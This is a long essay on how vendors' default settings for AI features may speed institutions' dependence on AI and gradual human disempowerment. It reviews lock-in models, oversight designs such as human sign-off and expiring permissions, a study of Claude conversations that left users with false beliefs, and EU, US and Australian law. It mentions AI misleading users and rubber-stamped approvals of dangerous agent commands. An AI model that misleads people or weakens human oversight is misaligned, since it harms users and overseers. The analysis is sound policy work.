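| 6 | −4 to +16 | 60% | 100% |
| 10 | 0 to +20 | 80% | 100% |
| 14 | +4 to +24 | 100% | 100% |

If x is the rise in benefits, adoption is (6 + x) ÷ 20 under opt-in and (14 + x) ÷ 20 under opt-out, up to a maximum of 100%. To reach any given level of adoption, benefits must therefore rise by 8 more under opt-in than under opt-out, which is twice the cost of changing the setting. If benefits rise by 1 a year, opt-in lags by eight years. If they rise by 4 a year, it lags by two. As long as AI keeps improving, adoption reaches 100% under either default, and faster improvement shortens the lag.

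The result is different if leaving becomes more expensive. Suppose every institution has adopted the system and the cost of leaving has risen to 8. Benefits then fall back to the first range, perhaps because the vendor raises its prices or the system turns out to be less reliable than expected. Only institutions that lose more than 8 from using it will leave, so 90% stay, although only 30% would adopt the system afresh. Four in ten institutions therefore keep a system that makes them worse off.

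That outcome does not depend on the original default, because adoption had reached 100% either way. The default has a permanent effect only if benefits fall before adoption under opt-in has caught up. Suppose benefits rise by 6 and then fall back, while the cost of leaving rises to 8 as before. Under opt-out, adoption reaches 100% and then drops to 90%. Under opt-in, it reaches 60% and stays there, because the institutions that adopted had the most to gain and none now loses enough to leave. The lasting difference is 30 percentage points. It would have been 10 points if the cost of leaving had stayed at 4.

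Lock-in could thus make a large part of a default's effect permanent. But the rise in the cost of leaving from 4 to 8 is an assumption, and no study has measured the equivalent for an AI assistant. The model also measures adoption, which falls far short of delegation, and benefits to the institution rather than to the people it serves. An agency might save money with a system that leaves applicants with nobody to argue with. Rising benefits in the model therefore don't necessarily help the public, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of divergence.

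### Would competition have the same effect anyway?

If AI gives firms a large advantage, they will adopt it whatever the default, and those that don't will lose business to those that do. In the model, this corresponds to benefits so large that a cost of 4 hardly matters. Defaults would then matter little, and competition would drive adoption, more or less as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

This objection is convincing for a software company or a trading firm, which soon suffers if it falls behind its competitors, but less so for a passport office, which has no competitors and will survive if it keeps its old procedures. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to adopt AI too, because it is efficient and other states have it, but that pressure probably reaches a passport office slowly. Defaults may therefore matter most in public bodies, where inertia is strong and people cannot take their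 business elsewhere.

Competition may force a company to use AI agents but leave open whether the agents ask for approval before they act. However, a firm that insisted on manual approval could fall behind, since Anthropic's business customers complete more code when Anthropic's agent runs in auto mode. Defaults have the most influence when the options are about equally profitable, and these two may not be.

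### Can an office assistant take control of anything?

A program that summarises meetings has no authority to dismiss anyone or refuse a benefit claim. Every office in a country could use one while people still made all the decisions, so it is reasonable to doubt that such a tool contributes much to the loss of human control over institutions.

Whether defaults could speed this loss depends partly on what control means. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To do this, a person or an organisation must repeatedly find out what is happening, decide what to do and act on the decision. If any of these steps fails, they lose some control, even if no AI system gains any. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far less capable than a superintelligence can cause this kind of loss.

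If a housing minister reads AI summaries of tenants' complaints, and the summaries leave out most of the complaints about damp, the minister will not send inspectors. The minister's legal powers have not changed, and the assistant has no authority, but it affects what the minister knows. An administrator who switched on automatic summaries would not have meant to change housing policy.

But control exists at different levels, and Chin and colleagues stress that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. For example, the minister may read about the damp in a newspaper and get rid of the tool. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki do not count delegation as permanent disempowerment while people can still overrule the system, replace it or change the arrangement. On their definition, disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of getting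 their influence back.

It is therefore reasonable to doubt that switching on an assistant is itself a loss of control over an institution. Assistants could still do harm, because they can influence decisions they have no power to make. Whether that influence lasts depends on how hard it is for the institution to go back to working without them, and there is little evidence on this.

### Resistance and reversal

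Jedlička mainly objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues treat the public as onlookers, when history suggests that people will interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than those textile workers were.

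He also expects different countries to take different paths instead of all sliding into a "global and permanent" disempowerment. His reason is that the EU regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has stronger protections for workers, while the Chinese government keeps tight control over the technology and public debate.

The history of AI defaults gives this view some support. Vendors have made several features easier to turn off, and Microsoft at first left Claude off in Europe when it turned it on elsewhere. But that regional difference will end after only eleven months, through a vendor's decision rather than a public one. One setting is weak evidence about the future of whole societies, but it shows how a difference between regions can disappear.

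People also have to notice a change before they can resist it. Weavers could see the power loom, but someone whose benefit claim is handled oddly has no way of knowing that the office's software came with an AI assistant turned on by default. If defaults do contribute to a loss of control, they may provoke less opposition than redundancies or surveillance would.

Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a brief direct impact, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. If going back kept getting harder during that time, reversal would already be hard when the unrest came. His criticism is a good reason not to treat permanent disempowerment as the natural end of current trends, but it doesn't show that resistance would come early enough or succeed.

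### Who would lose control, and to whom?

Tom Davidson, in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, doubts that everyone would lose control. He argues that if wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. The leaders of the main AI companies and states could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose their power, and these leaders are few enough to coordinate. Davidson therefore finds the argument for gradual disempowerment convincing only if the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims people did not intend, or if a small group of people ends up with most of the power. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

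In his reply, Kulveit expects a powerful company or government to build and own the most capable advisers, through a long process that decides whose interests they serve. By then, he argues, weaker AI systems will already have spread through such institutions, made people less relevant to them and changed their incentives. If he is right, defaults could matter because they affect how far those weaker systems spread.

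If Davidson is right, defaults could matter for another reason. A vendor that can change a setting in thousands of organisations overnight has some power over all of them, even if its AI does exactly what the vendor wants. This concern requires fewer assumptions than gradual disempowerment and has better evidence, since vendors already make such changes. It is also more familiar, and less is at stake than in the permanent loss of human influence.

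Davidson makes two further points against slowing the process. Problems that develop slowly leave time to understand and correct them, possibly with the help of better AI, so it may be wise to wait. And if AI is well aligned, giving it more decisions might be good for people, because human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent. For example, AI might avoid wrongly refusing someone a pension where a tired official would not.

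Both points depend on whether institutions can reverse the decision to use AI. If an agency can try AI for five years and then return to human officials without much difficulty, it is sensible to wait and see how the AI performs. If the officials have gone and nobody remembers how they did the work, the agency has to be right the first time. An opt-out default adds to this problem only if it leads institutions to depend on AI before they have learned whether they can trust it.

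### What a study of real conversations measured

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest attempt so far to detect disempowerment in real AI use, studied individuals rather than institutions. It analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from Anthropic's consumer website and apps, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

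The researchers looked for conversations that might leave a person with false beliefs, with moral judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that went against their values. For example, some people sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me". One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. When the researchers compared these ratings with human reviewers' ratings, more than 95% were within one step of each other.

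Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, this rate would still mean 76,000 such cases daily. These figures measure potential harm, while signs that a person had actually come to believe something false appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a person had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

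The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. The risk in much office work is probably closer to that in software development, although it may be closer to that in relation ​ship conversations when a manager asks whether an employee is lazy or dishonest.

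In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the share with at least moderate potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude, its users, or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed. Users rated the conversations with at least moderate potential more positively than average.

The study was not designed to measure whether people are losing control of institutions. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not see whether a user's employer had handed any decisions to AI, whether a colleague could overrule them, or whether the employer could still manage without AI. They did not count a loss of skill as disempowerment unless it affected people's ability to see the world accurately and act on their values. A ministry could automate every decision on housing benefit without producing any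 conversation the study would flag. Conversely, Claude could badly mislead thousands of people about their marriages while their workplaces carried on as before.

The data also don't show the effect of defaults, because they came from consumer accounts, not from assistants that an employer had switched on. Sharma and colleagues suggest one possible link to institutions. They expect that, before AI competes with people directly, those who work with it will outcompete those who don't. If the work of people who use AI reflects their own values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still doing it. The study did not test this hypothesis.

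Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that bear more directly on this question, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount of money they spend without supervision, and their role in drafting laws. Researchers would have to collect these figures from the institutions themselves, since they do not appear in chat histories.

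## Could defaults slow that loss, and what would it cost?

If AI spreads faster when vendors switch it on by default, it should spread more slowly when they leave it off. But leaving it off would hold back useful tools as well as harmful ones, so anyone who sets a default needs a way to weigh the benefits against the harms. Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem in pensions, where employers choose a default savings rate for employees who may never change it.

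### The default that fewest people would leave

In 2003, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a rule of thumb for choosing the default that the fewest people will opt out of. Opting out takes effort, and people who don't bother are presumably content, or nearly so. *Optimal Default Options* (Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, 2020) works out when the rule holds.

Suppose opting out imposes a burden of c on a person, and their loss from keeping a default grows with the square of its distance from the option they would like best. They keep the default if that loss is less than c. If preferences are spread evenly across the range in which people keep the default, their average loss is c ÷ 3, because the average squared distance is a third of its maximum. Each person who stays therefore avoids a burden of c and loses a third of that on average.

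People may also exaggerate the cost of opting out, for instance because they have to fill in the form today and will benefit only in thirty years. If they behave as if the cost were c ÷ β, with β below 1, they put up with worse defaults, and the average net gain from staying falls to

c × [1 − 1 ÷ (3β)]

At β = 0.8, the gain is still 58% of c. It becomes negative when β is below one third, meaning people treat opting out as more than three times as costly as it is. The rule then reverses, and the best default is the one that leads the most people to choose for themselves.

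Bernheim and Mueller Gastell found that the rule does not reverse in this way when there are only a few distinct options and opting out is easy, because nearly everyone who keeps the default then prefers it. On this reasoning, an AI feature that can only be on or off should start in the state most people would pick, with extra weight given to the preferences of those who would find the setting hardest to change.

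### When it is better to make people choose

*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) compares defaults with active choice. In its model, changing a setting is more trouble on some days than on others. It makes sense to wait for an easy day, but people who procrastinate let the easy days pass too.

If people have similar needs and procrastinate little, the best policy is a default in the middle of the range of needs. If they procrastinate a lot, active choice is better, even when their needs differ only slightly. When needs vary widely and procrastination is mild, the best default suits people at one end of the range. People at the other end change it at once because it fits them so badly, while people whose needs are closer to the default can wait for a convenient moment.

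The model assumes that people know what they want. Carroll and colleagues think this is roughly true of how much to save, but not of how to invest the money, where they prefer a well-chosen default. Decisions about AI may divide in a similar way. A hospital knows what it wants its letters to say, but may have little idea how often an AI model invents a drug dose. It can sensibly choose how to use the tool and rely on someone better informed to choose a safe technical setting.

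Bernheim and Mueller Gastell also leave out the effort of working out what one wants, which is probably most of the effort in a decision about AI. Goldin and Reck argue in *Optimal defaults with normative ambiguity* that the best policy may be to minimise opt-outs or to induce active choice, depending on whether people keep a default by preference or by mistake. An administrator who leaves an AI setting alone could be an example of either.

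### When others bear the harm

Administrators choose settings for other people, so a low opt-out rate among administrators is not evidence that staff like a feature, let alone that benefit claimants do.

Suppose 100 agencies could let AI decide minor claims. Sixty would each gain 5 units of benefit from doing so, and 40 would each lose 5. Changing the setting uses up 1 unit, and 30% of agencies in each group never look at it. If the feature is on by default, 28 of the 40 agencies that would lose turn it off. If it is off by default, 42 of the 60 that would gain turn it on.

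| | On by default | Off by default |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies that change the setting | 28 | 42 |
| Agencies where AI decides claims | 72 | 42 |
| Total gain to agencies | 212 | 168 |
| Total after a harm to claimants of 2 per agency using AI | 68 | 84 |

Fewer agencies would switch away from an "on" default than from an "off" one, and agencies as a group are better off by 44 with "on". But it also puts AI in charge of claims at 30 more agencies. If each agency's use harms claimants by more than about 1.5 (44 ÷ 30), "off" is the better default. That threshold is less than a third of what a keen agency gains, so a fairly small harm to claimants can change the best default even when most agencies should still use the tool.

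A more cautious default can protect people less if too many institutions change it. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell studied choices along a scale that also benefit others. They found that when preferences follow a bell curve and biases are fairly mild, the best default is above the average preference, but by no more than one standard deviation. The same reasoning applies in reverse when the choice harms others. If agencies can choose what share of claims AI decides, the default share should be lower than the average agency would like, but not so low that nearly every agency changes it.

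These models also leave out lock-in. If an institution could easily adopt AI later but not easily give it up, it has another reason to start with AI off by default.

### Off until an administrator decides

A vendor could leave each AI feature off until an administrator switches it on. If nobody read the notice, the feature would stay off, and somebody would at least have to make a decision before staff got the tool.

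An online experiment on privacy suggests that defaults can have a large effect. In *Reconsidering Privacy Choices*, Kormylo and Adjerid asked people about subjects such as criminal history and sexual behaviour. Participants could log in, which linked their answers to their demographic details, or stay anonymous. When logging in was the default, 92% logged in, compared with 81% when they had to make an active choice and 51% when anonymity was the default.

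If the active choice best shows what people wanted, the protective default kept about 30 in every 100 people from something they would have chosen, while the permissive default brought in only 11 who would have refused. Kormylo and Adjerid warn that combining strong protections may make people overreact. An office that leaves a good AI tool off may miss out on benefits, as schools did when they waited for parents to opt in to text alerts.

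An "off" setting may also push staff towards unapproved AI, so the setting is safer when the office offers an approved way to get the same help.

Vendors can undermine a protective default if it loses them money. In *When Nudges Fail*, Willis (2013) argues that such defaults are unlikely to work without substantive regulation when firms have the motive and means to move people out of them. In a 2013 blog post of the same name, Willis explains that banks made the protective overdraft default more burdensome for customers to keep than to leave. An AI vendor could do the same by repeatedly prompting administrators to turn on a feature that is off by default, or by making other features depend on it.

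### Active choice at rollout

An institution could instead delay a rollout until somebody has answered yes or no for each AI feature. The employer that Carroll and colleagues studied got nearly all new staff to choose a savings rate without penalizing those who ignored the question. It sent them the pension form in a packet with other forms that the law required them to return, and the personnel department reminded those who forgot. Only 5% failed to return the pension form. An office could similarly attach the AI questions to a step it has to take anyway, such as signing the software contract.

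But people can choose without much thought, and the design of the screen can steer them. In *Nudging App Adoption*, Reeck, Posner and colleagues had 509 people complete a simulated set-up for a Covid-19 contact-tracing app. The wording, colour and position of the buttons made enabling the app look like the normal way to continue for some people and like the exception for others. In both versions, the app stayed off unless people enabled it, yet 79% enabled it when doing so looked normal, compared with 28% when it looked like the exception.

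In a follow-up, changing only the wording raised the share from 56% to 69%, and changing the colour and position as well raised it to 82%. The number of questions also mattered. In the first experiment, 59% enabled the app when one question covered all three of its features, compared with 49% when they had to agree to each in turn.

These were hypothetical decisions about an app that might have protected people's health. But Reeck and colleagues also report a test with nearly 600,000 visitors to a real jobs page, in which a blue button drew clicks from 12.7% and a grey one from 9.4%. A vendor could ask every administrator to make an active choice and still get the answer it wanted from most of them. To reduce this influence, the screen should give "yes" and "no" equal prominence and ask separately whether AI may read files, write drafts and take actions.

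### Advice on, action off

An institution can set AI to advise but not to act. Staff then get summaries and suggestions, but a person still has to send the letter or record the decision. This keeps much of the benefit, and the AI's mistakes do not take effect unless someone accepts them.

The protection is weak if staff accept nearly everything. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares AI drafts with those of the Grand Secretariat in Ming China, where officials drafted replies for the emperor because he could not deal with all the reports from the provinces. The paper describes such a draft as a powerful default because busy people settle for an answer that is good enough. A lawyer who checks an AI's legal brief properly may have to redo the work the AI was supposed to save. The comparison illustrates how advice can become a decision, but it does not show how often this happens in modern offices.

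### Human sign-off before consequential steps

A stricter rule requires a named person to approve any step that could seriously affect someone, such as stopping a payment. This gives the institution a chance to catch errors and gives the public someone to hold responsible.

Human sign-off can also become a rubber stamp, as it did with the software testers who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. *The Chancellor Trap* argues that the person then keeps formal responsibility while the machine has practical control, and the organisation can claim that a human exercised judgement. Such a sign-off may be worse than none, because it hides how the institution made the decision.

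Sienicki and Sienicki write that to intervene, a person needs enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop or limit the activity. An official who has to approve 300 decisions in a six-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is unlikely to be enough for a disputed claim. Sienicki and Sienicki do not think control requires people to approve every action. Limits on what the system may do, automatic monitoring and rehearsed responses to failure can reduce the number of approvals and give people more time for each.

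### Permission that expires unless renewed

A default could also put an end date on permission to use AI. If an office switched on a feature for one year and then forgot about it, the feature would switch off automatically instead of staying on.

But renewal may become routine. Kormylo and Adjerid gave each participant the same log-in decision in three successive studies and found that repetition strengthened the defaults' effect. The log-in rate rose by about 2% after each exposure when logging in was the default, and fell by about 4% when anonymity was the default. People might therefore give a renewal screen with "yes" already selected less scrutiny every year.

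A reminder without a deadline may achieve little. Carroll and colleagues examined a survey that asked employees who had not joined a pension plan about their saving and when they meant to join. Over the next four months, 3.3% of the 123 who answered joined the plan, compared with 3.7% of those who did not answer. The group that answered was small, but the survey evidently did not cause a large rise in enrolment.

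Expiry therefore needs a real consequence, which is also its main drawback. If the administrator is on leave when the permission lapses, staff could arrive on Monday to find that the tool they use for every case has stopped working. Several weeks' notice and a second person who can renew the permission would reduce this risk.

### A maintained way of working without AI

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut down an AI system but have no acceptable way to continue essential services without it. To avoid this, an office could keep giving some of its work to staff who do not use AI, so that they stay in practice and the necessary forms and records remain available.

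This option does the most of the six to prevent lock-in. But it costs money every month, and its benefit is invisible until something goes wrong, so managers may cut it first. A written emergency plan is cheaper but does little good if nobody has practised it.

Nobody has shown that any of these measures slows gradual disempowerment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that Kulveit and colleagues made it a research priority to learn how effective interventions are and to find the thresholds beyond which human influence becomes critically weak.

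### Websites that opted out of AI training

There is good evidence that protective defaults can reach many organisations at once. EU law lets AI developers copy lawfully accessible web content unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable form. The opt-out is usually a line in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers (programs that collect web pages) what they may take. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five countries in October 2026 and classified each opt-out by who had set it.

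The share of sites that had opted out of AI training ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. Defaults set by website platforms and hosting companies accounted for 15% to 78% of these opt-outs, depending on the country. The next table compares platforms that opt their customers out automatically with those that leave the choice to the site's owner.

| Platform | Who has to act | Share of its sites that opt out |
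|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish online shops) | Owner, to allow training | 95% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian online shops) | Owner, to allow training | 60–67% |
| Cloudflare's ready-made robots.txt file | Owner, to refuse training | 0.3–2.1% |
| Squarespace | Owner, to refuse training | 0.2% |

The platforms have different customers, so the default may not explain the whole gap. But archived pages suggest that Shoptet introduced its setting across its shops within a few weeks in August and September 2026, which is hard to explain as thousands of separate decisions by shopkeepers. Lawenda calculates that without Shoptet's setting, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.8% to 0.8%.

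The upper figure of 78% probably overstates the role of defaults. Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, an archive that omits most sites that block its crawler. Many of those sites had opted out in other ways. Platform defaults accounted for 71% of opt-outs on the Slovak list, but only 30% in a random sample of Slovak domains. The study also recorded only what sites declare and did not check whether AI developers respect it.

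Lawenda calls this kind of opt-out "delegated consent" because the platform sets it on the owner's behalf. A shopkeeper whose site is opted out of AI training may never have heard of the setting, and might even want AI companies to use the site. The study did not survey owners, and it is legally unsettled whether such a default counts as their decision.

A protective default, like one that automatically switches an AI tool on, can produce an outcome that nobody in the organisation chose. This may not matter if the aim is only to limit the use of AI. But a vendor that turns AI off for thousands of institutions could turn it on again in the same way, so relying on the vendor is a doubtful way to keep people in charge of their institutions.

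Of the three designs Lawenda describes, a default with a clear notice covers the most sites, and a question during set-up gives the best record of an informed choice. The third, having no default, leaves owners the most freedom, but most of them do nothing. For an institution adopting AI, a question during set-up seems best for the important powers, with those powers off until someone answers.

### A benefits office sets its defaults

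A hypothetical benefits office has 45 caseworkers, who handle 10,000 claims a month and spend 40 minutes on each. Its software supplier offers AI that can summarise claimants' files, draft letters and decide claims. Legal duties aside, the head of the office has to choose a default for each of these uses.

After testing file summaries on closed cases, the office turns them on by default for all caseworkers, who can turn them off. If a summary saves ten minutes a claim, it could free up to 1,667 hours a month, about the time of 11 caseworkers. If caseworkers had to opt in, the office might lose most of that time, and some staff might paste files into a public chatbot instead. Summaries can be wrong, but caseworkers can still check the original file.

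The main risk is that caseworkers stop opening the file. The software should link each statement to the page it came from, and caseworkers should have to open the relevant documents before they refuse a claim. The office also sends a random 5% of claims to caseworkers who do not use AI. This reduces the monthly saving by at most 83 hours, or about half of one person's time. In return, staff stay in practice and the office can compare error rates with and without AI.

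By default, the AI automatically drafts routine letters, such as those acknowledging a claim or asking for a missing payslip. These letters are easy to check, and a mistake usually causes only a delay. The AI drafts a refusal only after the caseworker has recorded the decision and the main reason for it. Otherwise, a fluent letter explaining why the claimant does not qualify could become the default decision. Automatic sending is off for all letters.

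In both cases, the caseworker sends the letter, because someone could lose their income if the appeal deadline is wrong. The extra step for refusals takes time, and a hurried caseworker may type only a few words to get past it. The head of the office should read a sample of the recorded reasons to see whether the step is still useful.

The setting that lets the AI decide claims would be off by default, because claimants bear most of the harm from a wrong refusal. Some will miss a rent payment or give up without appealing, so the office may never learn of its mistake. Human sign-off might not solve this. If the AI wrongly refused 200 claims a month, and caseworkers caught these errors only as often as the software testers refused dangerous commands, about 173 of the refusals would stand.

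But caseworkers make mistakes too. If they wrongly refuse 300 claims a month without AI, keeping it off leaves at least 100 more people a month without money they are owed than using it would. The office can't call "off" the safe choice until it has compared the mistakes made with and without AI. It should test the AI on closed cases whose correct outcome it knows and set a date for reviewing the result.

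If the AI does better, the office could let it approve simple claims, but not refuse any, for one year. Wrong approvals can also harm claimants, who may end up in debt if they have to repay the money, so caseworkers would check a random sample of the AI's approvals. The permission would lapse unless the head of the office renewed it after seeing the error rates. Only caseworkers could refuse claims, at least until the office could show that a claimant who appealed would reach someone able to decide the case without the AI.

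## Who can make an institution or a vendor change a default?

A benefits office can stop AI from deciding claims only if its supplier offers a setting to turn this off and doesn't override the office's choice. If the supplier doesn't do both, or nobody in the office checks the setting, any change has to come from outside. Regulators, courts, large customers and trade unions all have some power to intervene. Lawmakers designed most of these powers for other problems, such as privacy and monopoly, so they cover only some AI defaults.

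### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, regulates defaults directly. Article 25 applies to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. By default, the controller may process only the data that each specific purpose requires. The same rule covers how long the controller keeps the data and who can see them. Violating Article 25 can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

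In an office, the employer is usually the controller, and the vendor processes data on its behalf. The duty therefore falls mainly on the employer, although the vendor chose the setting. The regulation only encourages software makers to help. In its guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, tells controllers who buy off-the-shelf software to switch off functions that have no legal basis or do not fit their purposes.

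Copilot's Work Insights, for example, learns from an employee's chats and emails unless somebody turns it off. A European employer that missed the notice could not defend the setting by saying that Microsoft chose it. The employer would need a purpose that requires Copilot to learn from this material, and a legal basis for allowing this. It may well have both, but it has to be able to explain them, and an employer that merely kept the default can rarely do that.

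Article 25 has little bearing on whether people rely on AI. A firm could comply by limiting its assistant to three folders, then follow the assistant's advice on everything in them. Article 22 is more relevant because it restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and that a machine makes alone. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a person signs off on the final decision. It is unclear how heavily an official would have to rely on an AI recommendation for the same reasoning to apply, and people who do not know that AI was involved are unlikely to bring the case that would settle the question.

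### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. An organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

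These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and public benefits.

The date makes no difference for most office assistants, because the Act does not list writing emails or summarising meetings as high-risk uses. It does list selecting job applicants, evaluating employees and deciding who is entitled to public benefits. The classification depends on the system's purpose, so an office that starts using a general assistant to judge benefit claims can turn it into a high-risk system and take on its maker's legal duties. The administrator who left the assistant on might never hear that a team was using it this way.

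The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a decision, provided they do not profile people. A tool that summarises files might qualify, even if caseworkers read only the summaries before deciding.

Article 14 regulates how people supervise a high-risk system once it is running, but it doesn't require the system to be off by default. Awareness of automation bias may not protect supervisors much. Most of Anthropic's hired testers approved a dangerous command shown on their screens. An organisation that took the article seriously would also have to limit how many decisions each person supervises.

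### Google's default deals

American courts have treated defaults mainly as a way to shut out competitors. In August 2024 a federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in web search through exclusive distribution agreements. The *Final Judgment* (2025) of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, issued on 5 December 2025, set remedies that cover AI products as well as search. According to the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), AI chatbots had become a serious threat to search engines between the two stages of the case, and the judge wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance to chatbots.

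The judgment applies to devices sold in the United States. In practice, it treats Google's Gemini app like this:

| What Google might want to do | Under the judgment |
|---|---|
| Pay a phone maker to make Gemini the default | Allowed, for up to one year at a time |
| Pay a phone maker not to install a rival's AI app | Barred |
| License its app store only to phone makers that also install Gemini | Barred |
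| Pay a browser maker for the default in ordinary windows only if Gemini is also the default in private ones | Barred |
| Supply Search, Assistant and Gemini in one package | Allowed, if the phone maker can disable any it declines |

Google must renegotiate its default deals every year, which Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) describes as a chance for rivals, especially AI companies, to compete for the best positions. Each deal expires unless the phone maker renews it, but the phone maker has a strong financial incentive to accept the highest bid. If Google can outbid everyone each year, phone buyers will see no difference.

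The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* explains that Google may still pay for default placement if it does not demand exclusivity. The judge rejected a complete ban on payments because he expected it to harm third parties. He also declined to order choice screens, which ask people to pick a provider before they can continue.

Little of this applies to office software. The government had proposed covering any product that uses generative AI. The judge thought this far too broad, since it would have included AI functions in Gmail, Drive and Google Photos that are unrelated to looking things up. He limited the definition to products whose principal functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics, which covers the Gemini app but probably not a button in Gmail that shortens a message.

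Both sides have appealed. Antitrust enforcers want the appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that Google otherwise remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding, arguing that it competed on merit (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

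Australia has penalised a simpler version of the same practice. Between December 2019 and March 2021, the phone companies Telstra and Optus agreed to install only Google's search engine on the Android phones they sold, in return for a share of the advertising revenue. Google admitted that this was likely to reduce competition substantially, and a court ordered it to pay A$55 million, according to *Google ordered to pay $55m in penalties for anti-competitive conduct*, a notice from the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC).

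### Choice screens and the Teams commitments

The EU requires the choice screens that the American judge refused to order. Under the Digital Markets Act, the largest platform companies have had to show them since March 2024. For example, a person using a designated browser for the first time must be able to choose a search engine from a list of the main ones. The requirement also applies to virtual assistants, but only those the Commission has designated, and an AI button inside a spreadsheet does not obviously count as one. The screens are also meant for the person using the device, whereas in an office an administrator usually decides.

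Choice screens may also change less than their supporters hope. When Allcott and colleagues made Google users choose a search engine, Bing's share of their searches rose by only about one percentage point.

The European Commission's case about Microsoft Teams is a closer precedent for Copilot because it concerned bundling in office software. Slack, which makes workplace messaging software, complained to the Commission in July 2020 that Microsoft was tying Teams to its office suites. In September 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Microsoft to sell the suites without Teams at a lower price and to make it easier for competing products to work with Microsoft's. The main commitments last seven years.

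A similar remedy for AI would let customers who do not want Copilot buy a cheaper suite without it. But five years passed between Slack's complaint and the commitments, and by then many offices had built their routines around Teams. Microsoft can change a default within weeks, so an authority that takes years over each case will mostly deal with defaults people are already used to.

Competition law also has a more basic limit, which is that it protects the choice between suppliers, but every supplier may still ship AI switched on. If a phone maker replaces Gemini with a rival's assistant, the court's remedy has worked, but the phone still has an AI assistant that its owner did not ask for. Similarly, a competition authority might welcome Claude as a second supplier in Copilot, but this would not help an office that wanted less AI.

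### Copilot in home subscriptions

Consumer law can apply when a company misleads people about whether they have to accept AI at all. The ACCC is suing Microsoft over its subscriptions for home users, and sets out the allegations in its notice *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*.

In October 2024 Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans in Australia and announced higher prices. The annual price rose from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan. Microsoft sent two emails to subscribers with automatic renewal and published a blog post. According to the ACCC, the emails and post gave about 2.7 million people the impression that they had to accept Copilot at the new price or cancel.

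Subscribers had a third option, a "Classic" plan that kept their existing features at the old price without Copilot. To find it, they had to open their account, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. Few people who need Word will start cancelling their subscription to look for another plan. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft hid the Classic plan deliberately, to keep more people on the higher-priced plan.

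If all 2.7 million subscribers renewed at the higher price, they would have paid an extra A$108 million to A$135 million in a year. That is an upper limit, since some cancelled or found the Classic plan, and others may have wanted Copilot. The maximum penalty for each breach is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit to the company or, if nobody can determine the benefit, 30% of its turnover during the breach period. If the regulator wins, the law could make such a default unprofitable.

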